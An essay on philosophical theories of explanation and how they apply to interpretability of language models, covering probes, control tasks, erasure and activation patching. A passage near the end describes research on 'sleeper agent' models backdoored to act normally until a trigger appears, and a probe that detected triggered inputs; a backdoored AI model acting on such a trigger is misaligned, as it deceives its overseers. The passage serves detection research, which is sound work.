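In the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, a factor $C$ causes an outcome $E$ if some possible intervention on $C$ would change $E$, or the probability of $E$, by a route that goes only through $C$. A flagpole's height causes the length of its shadow because lengthening the pole would lengthen the shadow. The reverse isn't true, since the pole stays the same when the shadow lengthens towards evening. Similarly, birth control pills don't explain why a man named Jones isn't pregnant, because he still wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking them. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) describes explaining something as tracing causal dependences of this sort. A good explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if things had been different.

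Explanations are no longer required to cite laws of nature. Woodward (2000) argues that a generalization can explain if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with Hooke's law, $F = -kX$, under which a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far we stretch it. The spring breaks if we stretch it too far, so this is hardly a law of nature, but within its range we can use it to predict the force at other lengths. Some explanations are also deeper than others. Newton's law of gravitation explains a falling stone better than Galileo's rule that its speed grows in proportion to time, because we can also use Newton's law to predict how the stone would fall if the Earth were heavier.

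Neural networks suit this account unusually well, since researchers can carry out almost any intervention they can describe. To test the direction hypothesis, they would run the model on "The key to the cabinet", raise $a$ to a value typical of plural subjects, and see whether "are" overtakes "is". Then they would lower $a$ for "The keys to the cabinet" and check for the reverse. They would have to confirm that the change affects the verb only through grammatical number, rather than through something else encoded along the same direction. They would also have to report which nouns and verbs the result holds for, how long the sentence can be, and how much $a$ can change before the model's output becomes incoherent.

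Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that on Woodward's account the most detailed explanation is always the best. We can answer more questions about what would have happened with all 2,048 numbers in the activation than with $a$ alone, and more still with a record of every multiplication in the network. Woodward replies that a coarse variable can make finer ones irrelevant. Researchers could therefore test the hypothesis in another way, by holding $a$ fixed, changing the activation in the remaining 2,047 dimensions, and checking whether the choice of verb stays the same. If it does, we need no more detail than $a$ to explain that choice.

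Some explanations don't seem to involve interventions. A mother can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3, and nobody can intervene on arithmetic. Likewise, we can explain without an experiment why a model that reads only the last three words fails at subject-verb agreement after "to the cabinet". Its input is the same whether the subject is singular or plural, and a function can't have two values for one input.

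### Mechanisms

A randomized trial can show that a drug cures a disease without showing how the drug works. The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that scientists, especially in biology, explain by describing mechanisms. They defined a mechanism as entities and activities organized to produce a phenomenon, leading from set-up conditions to termination conditions. A standard example is the nerve impulse, in which the entities are the cell membrane, its channels and the ions on either side, and the channels open and close in a particular order. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies this definition to neural networks.

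Craver distinguishes explanatory models from phenomenal models, which describe what a system does without capturing its causal structure. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that fit the nerve impulse very well. The equations include a role for channels opening and closing but do not describe how this happens at the molecular level, so Craver calls the model a mechanism sketch. In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned the distinction into a requirement called model-to-mechanism mapping. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. Other philosophers have since tightened this requirement for models of the mind.

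By this standard the direction hypothesis is also a sketch, because it identifies one variable in the middle of a process. Rabiza describes two steps toward completing it. Decomposition breaks the system into parts and its task into smaller tasks, and localization finds which part performs which task. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the model has to detect that "keys" is plural, carry that information three words along, and use it to raise the probability of "are". A mechanist would want evidence for a component at each stage and for how each component affects the next. The circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b comes closer to this, although it doesn't account for the whole preference.

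It's also unclear whether a direction is a component at all. A neuron is at least a distinct unit in the program, while a direction can be a pattern across thousands of units. Rabiza treats neurons as abstractions of parts of the physical hardware, but concedes that the sense in which network structures count as entities needs more discussion.

Philosophers also disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Craver wants as much relevant detail as possible. Michael Strevens would remove every detail that the outcome doesn't depend on. To explain why a window shattered, we can drop the facts that affected only where the cracks ran. Likewise, an explanation of which verb the model prefers could leave out components that change how strongly it prefers "are" but never whether it does.

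In some cases, the parts hardly seem to matter. Magnets and fluids behave very similarly near their critical points, where a magnet loses its magnetism and the difference between liquid and gas disappears. They are made of quite different things, so a complete description of the mechanism in a magnet would not explain why a fluid behaves similarly.

### How-possibly explanations and minimal models

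Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling studied segregation with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. Suppose each coin stays put if at least a third of its neighbors are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to an empty square that meets this condition. After enough moves the coins usually end up in blocks of one kind, although every coin would have stayed in a neighborhood where the other kind outnumbered its own two to one.

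The checkerboard model gives a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. It shows that a city can become segregated even if its residents don't want segregation. A how-actually explanation describes the mechanism that produced the phenomenon. To explain Chicago this way, a researcher would need evidence the checkerboard can't supply about what residents wanted and why they moved, and would also have to consider landlords, mortgage lenders and laws that kept people apart.

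A programmer could set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it stored the subject's number along one direction and used that direction to predict the matching verb form. That would be a how-possibly explanation of agreement in transformers, but only experiments on Pythia can show whether Pythia works the same way.

The checkerboard is also a minimal model, one that leaves out nearly everything about the real system, including rents, schools and jobs. Some philosophers, among them Robert Batterman, think minimal models can explain precisely because they omit so much. If systems with very different parts behave alike, as magnets and fluids do, an explanation of the likeness has to show that the differences don't matter. Someone therefore has to vary the details, not just leave them out, and find that the pattern persists. On the checkerboard, this could mean changing the size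 of the board or the rule for moving.

The equivalent for language models would be to train many models from different random starting points, at different sizes and on different texts, and look for a number direction in each. If they all had one, we would need to explain it by what the models share, such as the task of predicting text, and the parts of any single network would be irrelevant.

### Unification

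Newton's laws apply to moons, tides and cannonballs, and the derivations look much the same apart from the values that go into them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that the laws are explanatory because of this shared pattern. In his view, we understand the world better when we can derive more facts from fewer patterns of argument. An explanation is then a derivation that belongs to the best available collection, the one with the most conclusions and the fewest and strictest patterns. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) similarly describes explanation as finding the smallest set of reusable mechanisms that accounts for the most observations.

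Kitcher answers the flagpole problem by noting that we normally explain an object's height by how it was made or how it grew. This works for flagpoles and for buried pipes, which cast no shadow, so deriving heights from shadows would add another pattern of derivation without adding any conclusions. Critics replied that the laws of mechanics let us calculate where the planets are today from their positions and velocities next year. These backward derivations use the same laws as the forward ones and cover just as many systems, so they unify as much, but where Mars will be next year doesn't explain where it is now.

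A unificationist would give little weight to a direction that explained only "is" and "are". The case would be stronger if the same direction also governed "has" and "have" or "walk" and "walks", and if similar arguments worked for tense or gender and in other models.

Kitcher and Woodward disagree about whether finding the same mechanism elsewhere improves an explanation. Biologists might explain how a neural circuit works in one kind of animal and then find the same circuit in many others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on causal approaches, an interventionist would say that the later findings do nothing to improve the original explanation, because we learn nothing more from them about what the first animal's behavior depends on. By the same reasoning, finding Pythia's number direction in GPT-2 does not improve the explanation of Pythia's behavior. That seems right if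 we want to know why Pythia gives "are" a higher probability, but we need findings like the one in GPT-2 to explain why language models in general do so.

### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Researchers who look inside networks for causal steps call their field mechanistic interpretability, a name they have used loosely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

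- **Model-level:** The explanation is about the network itself and not the product around it. This excludes explaining a chatbot's answer by the reasoning it wrote down first.
- **Ontic:** The explanation refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" is a causal story, but there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** The explanation gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" names something real but gives no steps.
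- **Falsifiable:** The explanation leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

Woodward and the mechanists clearly influenced this list more than Hempel did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the law that all metals expand when heated doesn't give a causal-mechanistic explanation of a metal rod's expansion, because such an explanation has to describe how the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and move apart.

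The direction hypothesis is model-level and falsifiable, but it lacks the chain of steps. A strict reader would also reject the circuit in Pythia-1b as incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there is no obvious test of whether the direction is real, and they borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether an activation represents something. First, the activation must contain information about the subject's number. Second, the model must use that information, so removing it should make the model worse at choosing verbs. Third, the activation must be able to misrepresent the subject's number. If researchers insert the plural value into "The key to the cabinet", the model should produce "are", as if there were several keys.

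### Does a network contain an explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also defend the bolder thesis that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. The ideal version, which they call an "ur-explanation", is a full account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. Researchers' explanations can therefore be right or wrong. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the network's activations at each layer.

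Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, which is that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so well without being approximately true. They first apply it to networks, arguing that a network that predicts new data well must have internal structures that correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's account of the network, arguing that if the account predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, it probably comes close to the ur-explanation.

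Whether the thesis is true depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Salmon thought explanations were structures in the world, so the mechanism itself explains the phenomenon. In that sense a network contains an explanation of its behaviour, but so does a thermometer. Hempel and Oppenheim thought an explanation consists of sentences, and a network's weights contain none, so networks aren't special on this view either.

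Unlike a thermometer, a neural network compresses regularities in its training data as it learns to generalize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this makes networks special, because they regard explanations as compressions that help people understand. But they point out that a zip file is also a compression, and it generally makes nothing easier to understand. They call the record of every step in a network's computation the "straightforward explanation", and say that it proves what the output will be but isn't concise or illuminating. It is also perfectly faithful by their definition. Researchers improve on this record by choosing variables and leaving things out. So it seems more accurate to say that a network contains a mechanism, which someone may explain. The distinction between the two kinds of faithfulness still holds, because a description can be wrong about a mechanism even if it gets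 every output right.

The argument from miracles is also weaker than it looks, because Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well even though epicycles don't exist. Even if predictive success shows that a network has some real structure, it doesn't support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conclusion that only one account of that structure is correct. They also assume that people could understand the account, and leave defending that assumption to later work.

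Posner and colleagues reject the thesis on different grounds. They write that explanatory organization "cannot simply be extracted after training" and that training itself has to encourage it. They cite, among other evidence, a study of networks that predicted the orbits of planets accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics. This is evidence against expecting every network that predicts the planets' orbits to contain an explanation of them, though the network itself may still be explainable, since whatever it computes in place of Newton's laws is still a mechanism.

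### More than one way to take a network apart

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against the assumption, which it calls the "One True Decomposition", that there is one right way to divide a network into parts. A single ur-explanation would presumably require such a division. In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. The firing of a neuron is a simple step in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic or more real, and scientists choose a level according to what they want to know or control.

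Interpretability researchers meet this problem when they use sparse autoencoders, programs that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large list. Researchers get fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones depending on the settings they choose. A feature for plural nouns might split into one for plural animals and one for plural tools. Many researchers take this splitting as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single true set, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

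This is convincing for descriptions at different levels, because a number direction and a circuit of neurons that write to it and read from it can both be real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since they say researchers can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. But their measure of faithfulness compares an explanation with the network layer by layer, so if a correct account skips several layers, there is nothing to compare at those layers.

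Even a pluralist can't accept two explanations that contradict each other. If one team says an attention head carries the subject's number and another says it makes no difference to the verb, at least one of them is wrong about that head. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with a real case in which two teams studied the same task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but described incompatible mechanisms.

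### Virtues for choosing between explanations

To decide such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these properties from Bayesian statistics, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel's ideas about laws.

| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation gives the existing data a high probability |
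| Descriptiveness | It does so for each result taken separately |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for results together better than one at a time |
| Precision | It narrows down what data we should expect |
| Power | It narrows down single results |
| Unification | It narrows down how different results go together |
| Prior | It is plausible given what we already know |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
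| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It gives new data a high probability |
| Falsifiability | It has testable consequences |
| Hardness to vary | Small changes make it worse |
| Nomologicity | It draws on general laws or principles about networks |

An explanation must be falsifiable and give a causal mechanism. Among explanations that meet both requirements, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

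They define most of these mathematically. For results $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and an explanation $E$, co-explanation is

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, x_2, \ldots \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)\cdots}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks a model uses one direction for all verbs but isn't sure which of two candidates it is. Changing one candidate then has a probability of 1/2 of reversing "is" and "are", and the same probability of reversing "has" and "have". If it reverses one pair it must reverse the other, so the probability of reversing both is 1/2 rather than the product, 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the co-explanation is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. It would be zero if each verb might have its own direction and the two results were independent.

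An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

$$\log P(x_1, x_2, \ldots \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. This is essentially Katzir's sum $|H| + |D:H|$ with the sign reversed, so an explanation that does well on one measure does well on the other.

Which explanation is simpler depends on how we measure complexity. If we count entities, one direction is simpler than a circuit of ten neurons. If we count the bits needed to write the explanation down, the circuit may be simpler, because the direction may need 2,048 weights, while the ten neurons are already in the network and need only ten labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability has no settled definition of simplicity.

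Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate current methods by these virtues. Circuit explanations do well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, co-explanation and general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and say little about how it relates to others. They are more hopeful about compact proofs, a method in which researchers use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives the highest bound but takes the most computation. A good explanation lets researchers prove a bound nearly as high with much less computation, so the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together. In 2025, however, nobody knew how to get useful proofs for much larger models.

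## Probes: what a representation contains and what the model uses

Before researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations carries the subject's number, they have to find the direction, usually by training a probe. According to Barez and colleagues, work on probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. The best-known arguments about what probing proves date from 2019 and 2020 and concern ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Both models are now old and small, but the same problems come up with newer ones.

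### Training and testing a probe

To look for grammatical number in Pythia-1b, a researcher would take four steps:

1. Collect a few thousand sentences and label each subject as singular or plural.
2. Run the model on every sentence and save the activation at one layer and position, such as the last word before the verb. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
3. Train the probe on most of the saved activations, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels.
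4. Test the probe on the remaining activations, preferably from sentences with nouns it has not met.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights, and $g$ turns the result into probabilities. For a choice between singular and plural, $W$ can be a single row of 2,048 weights, so training the probe amounts to choosing the direction $d$ in the direction hypothesis. A nonlinear probe puts one or more layers of neurons between the activation and the answer, and can find patterns that no single direction captures.

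A probe's accuracy score means little without a baseline. One probe of BERT labeled names of people, places and so on with 93.5% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%, because most words aren't names.

### A syntax tree as a set of distances

Most probes are trained to predict one label per word. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole syntax tree of a sentence. Hewitt's accompanying post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food. A dependency tree shows this by linking each word to the word it depends on. In this tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, through "to", "ran" and "chef".

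Anyone who knows the number of links between every two words can rebuild the tree, apart from the direction of the links, by joining the words that are one link apart. Hewitt and Manning therefore asked whether distances between activations match distances in the tree. Activations also encode much that has nothing to do with syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix $B$, which picks out and rescales some directions and discards others. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is then

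$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Suppose $B$ reduces each activation to two numbers and places "was" at $(0, 0)$, "chef" at $(1, 0)$ and "store" at $(1, \sqrt{3})$. The squared distance from "was" to "chef" is $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$, and from "was" to "store" it is $1^2 + (\sqrt{3})^2 = 4$. From "chef" to "store" it is 3, which is also the number of links between them.

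Hewitt and Manning trained a single matrix $B$ for all sentences, using newspaper text with trees drawn by human annotators. Training minimized the gap between the squared distances and the true number of links. For each new sentence, they joined the words into the tree with the smallest total distance and counted how many links matched the annotators' tree.

| What the tree comes from | Links correct |
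|---|---|
| Joining each word to the next, with no model | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The syntactic information also took up few dimensions. Each activation had 1,024, but accuracy stopped improving once $B$ kept 64 or 128. A similar probe for depth in the tree identified the main word of the sentence 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the untrained layer.

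This is better evidence than a high score for parts of speech, because the probe is simple and tests a definite claim about geometry. The 23-point gap over the untrained layer must come from something BERT learned, but it's less clear that BERT learned syntax in the linguist's sense. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that such probes pick up other statistical cues that correlate with the tree, so it tests two probes under varied linguistic conditions.

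Hewitt also tried sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together, even when Hewitt changed the verb to the wrong number, so it wasn't just pairing words that matched in number. But BERT had the whole sentence as input, including the verb, so the demonstration doesn't show that BERT would use these distances to choose a verb.

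### From "decodable" to "represented"

When a probe succeeds, researchers may be tempted to make three claims, each stronger than the last. A property is decodable if some probe can predict it from the model's activations on new sentences. The model represents the property if its own training put the information there in an accessible form, so that the probe only has to read it. The model uses the property if its later computation depends on that information.

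A probe can learn to predict a property that the representation does not itself encode. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb". It can do this with vectors that identify words but contain no information about grammar.

A probe can score very well by memorizing words. Suppose the test text has 1,000 words, 950 of which also occur in the training text. The probe memorizes the usual part of speech of each training word and guesses "noun" for the rest. If 40 of the 950 appear in an unusual role, like "love" as a verb, it gets 910 right. If 10 of the 50 new words are nouns, its accuracy is 92%. If we instead give every word in the vocabulary a random label and retrain the probe, each word has the same label in every sentence, so the probe gets all 950 right. If it again gets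 10 of the new words right, it scores 96%, higher than it did on real parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this into a test. They gave every word a random label, called the result a control task, and defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The imaginary probe above has a selectivity of $-4$ points. Hewitt and Liang measured these values for probes of ELMo's first layer, with 45 parts of speech:

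| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 neurons could have achieved its score mostly by memorizing. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, a nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on real trees and 93.0% on random rules.

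Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognize there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticize control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objecting that random labels remove the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. They also ask why a probe should be penalized for memorizing, when people learn words that way. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although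 other tests had suggested the opposite. A low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a network fails to represent the property, only that the probe's accuracy can't show whether it does.

### The sentence already contains everything

Pimentel and colleagues had a more basic objection. Let $T$ be a grammatical label, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the network's activations for it. We can measure what the activations tell us about the label by their mutual information,

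$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is our uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. The argument takes three steps:

1. The network computes $R$ from $S$, and a computation can lose information but can't add any. So $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
2. Activations are long lists of numbers, so two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same ones. In principle, then, someone could work back from $R$ to $S$, which gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$.
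3. Therefore $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$.

BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would succeed for that reason alone, and we would learn about English and nothing about BERT from its success. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that Hewitt and Liang posed a false choice between a probe that finds structure and one that learns the task. To measure information, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train.

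"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" used powerful probes to compare a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT reduced it to 0.23, so the contextual information in BERT removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In theory it can't do worse, because its activations also identify the word. It did worse in Basque, Turkish and other languages because the probes failed to extract information that the activations contained.

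I think the theorem is correct and shows that mutual information is the wrong measure of representation. By this measure, an encrypted letter is as informative as a plain one, as long as it can in principle be decrypted. But how well the rest of the network can use the information depends on how easily it can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction more carefully.

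Voita and Titov had proposed such a definition shortly before, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They add the bits needed to describe the probe to the bits needed to describe the labels once we have the probe. Katzir uses the same sum to compare theories. A probe that memorizes thousands of arbitrary labels takes more bits to describe than a single direction that separates singular from plural. On this view, a model can represent a property to a greater or lesser degree.

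Ease of extraction also explains why researchers prefer linear probes. The next layer of a transformer starts by multiplying the activation by fixed weights, so it can read a direction immediately but can't run an elaborate decoder. If a linear probe can tell whether the subject is singular or plural, later layers could use that information too, but the probe doesn't show whether they do.

### Erasing a property

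Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting a property from BERT's activations and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed its direction. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the new activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, then $\tilde{h} = (0, 4)$, and the probe's reading is zero for every input. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the process until a new probe did no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

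Before any directions were removed, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions removed from the last layer, which has 768 dimensions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
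| Names | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used something in the part-of-speech directions. A probe could also identify the starts of phrases with accuracy well above chance, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the study's six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085. Six is a small sample, but the phrase result is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can decode. The result for dependencies is weaker evidence, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions leaves almost nothing of the activation.

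BERT scored 94% because the word it had to predict was visible in the input. With the word hidden, as in training, it got about 57% right. Removing part-of-speech information cut this to 33.3%, against 54.6% for the random control. Accuracy on determiners such as "a" and "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". With the word hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and Elazar and colleagues found larger effects in the middle layers. So a null result in the last layer doesn't show that BERT ignores phrases altogether.

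Erasure has other weaknesses. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove properties correlated with the target. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, without masking the input words, probes of later layers recovered most of it. Barez and colleagues add that a model may keep working after an erasure because it has the same information elsewhere.

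Also, deleting a property shows only that the model gets worse without it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) instead changes the property's value, for example from singular to plural, which tests a more specific prediction than a loss of accuracy.

### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still treat accurate prediction as proof of knowledge. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular example. Psychologists have listed features that people associate with words, such as "bird" for "raven". A word's embedding is the vector a language model gives the word before adding context. Several studies trained a model to predict the listed features from embeddings and concluded that the embeddings contained the features.

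Herasimchyk and colleagues reproduced the method with BERT and then ran it on corrupted lists, one of which had 541 nouns and 2,526 features. They scored the ten most likely features for each noun with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong features and missed ones.

| Features to predict | F1 |
|---|---|
| The real ones | 0.25 |
| The real ones, but with random categories (a raven might be a fruit or a building) | 0.23 |
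| Random ones, with the same number for each noun | 0.10 |
| The real ones, predicted from the real ones | 0.27 |

In the last row, which shows the ceiling, the method had the answers as its input and still scored only 0.27, partly because 67% of the features belong to a single noun and can't be learned from other nouns. A score of 0.25 therefore reflects the list and the method more than it reflects BERT.

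Another list has ratings of 534 words on 62 scales, such as how bright each thing is. The predicted ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues then replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale. Predictions of these meaningless numbers had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the actual values.

When the researchers checked whether each word kept its ten nearest neighbors, the real ratings scored 0.56 and the word lengths 0.30. They conclude that the embeddings match human ratings on which words are similar, but that this doesn't show which features make the words similar. Their conclusion is convincing for the ratings. The test with false categories is weaker than it looks, because a noun on that list has 13 features on average and most of them stayed correct. The real features were also much easier to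 predict than the random ones, so the embeddings must contain some information about them. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) extends the criticism to the "prediction-as-explanation assumption" behind this line of research.

More careful studies now control for specific shortcuts that a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether inserting an activation from the model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.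 The labels come from interventions, so these probes are tied more closely to the model's behavior than a probe for parts of speech is.

In their standards for probing, Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report control tasks, keep probes simple, compare layers, repeat the work with different random seeds and data, and intervene on the model to test any claim that it uses the information a probe finds. They don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. They also warn against treating a failed probe as proof that the information is absent.

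### Which explanations a probe can support

A probe for grammatical number can satisfy Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation fairly easily, because a reliable link between the probe's reading and the verb is enough. This holds even if the reading has no influence on the verb, just as a shadow has no influence on the flagpole that casts it.

On Woodward's account, a probe can help explain the activation. If changing only "key" to "keys" raises the probe's reading, then the reading depends on the subject's number. This doesn't explain the verb the model produces, because nobody has changed the activation and observed the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that even this intervention may activate pathways that are normally dormant.

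A mechanist would learn from a probe where the information is available, but not which components put it there or use it. The result is at most a how-possibly explanation of the verb, because it shows only that the number is in a form that later layers could use. The structural probe has some appeal for a unificationist, since one matrix recovers distances in thousands of sentences, but it unifies the model's activations, not its predictions.

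These results don't explain human language or the world. Annotators supplied the trees that Hewitt and Manning's probe had to match, so its success can't show that speakers have such trees in their heads. Researchers have also probed networks trained on board games and planetary orbits, but, as Posner and colleagues insist, those researchers are still interpreting the model.

Probes remain useful for suggesting where to intervene and for checking whether activations reveal private information. They can also warn of harmful behavior without identifying its cause. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. The team asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the average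 activation for one answer from that for the other. The resulting direction separated triggered from normal inputs with a score above 0.99 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the team had used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behavior to find it. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two groups, so it might miss a model in which the difference was smaller.

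## Circuits: explaining how a model produces an output

Unlike probes, which only find information in a model, a circuit is meant to show which parts of the model use that information and what they do with it. How much a circuit explains depends on whether it predicts the effects of new interventions and whether it holds beyond the examples it came from.

### Swapping activations between runs

The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. Instead of erasing an activation, which may remove too much, researchers replace it with one from another sentence, so only the difference between the two sentences changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how to find out where a model handles the location of the Colosseum:

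1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved version. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. See how far the probabilities have shifted from "Rome" to "Paris".
5. Repeat for every other component.

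If "Paris" overtakes "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the second prompt were an Italian version of the first, the experiment would instead locate where the model stores the prompt's language. Neither experiment would detect a component that makes the answer a place name, whatever the landmark.

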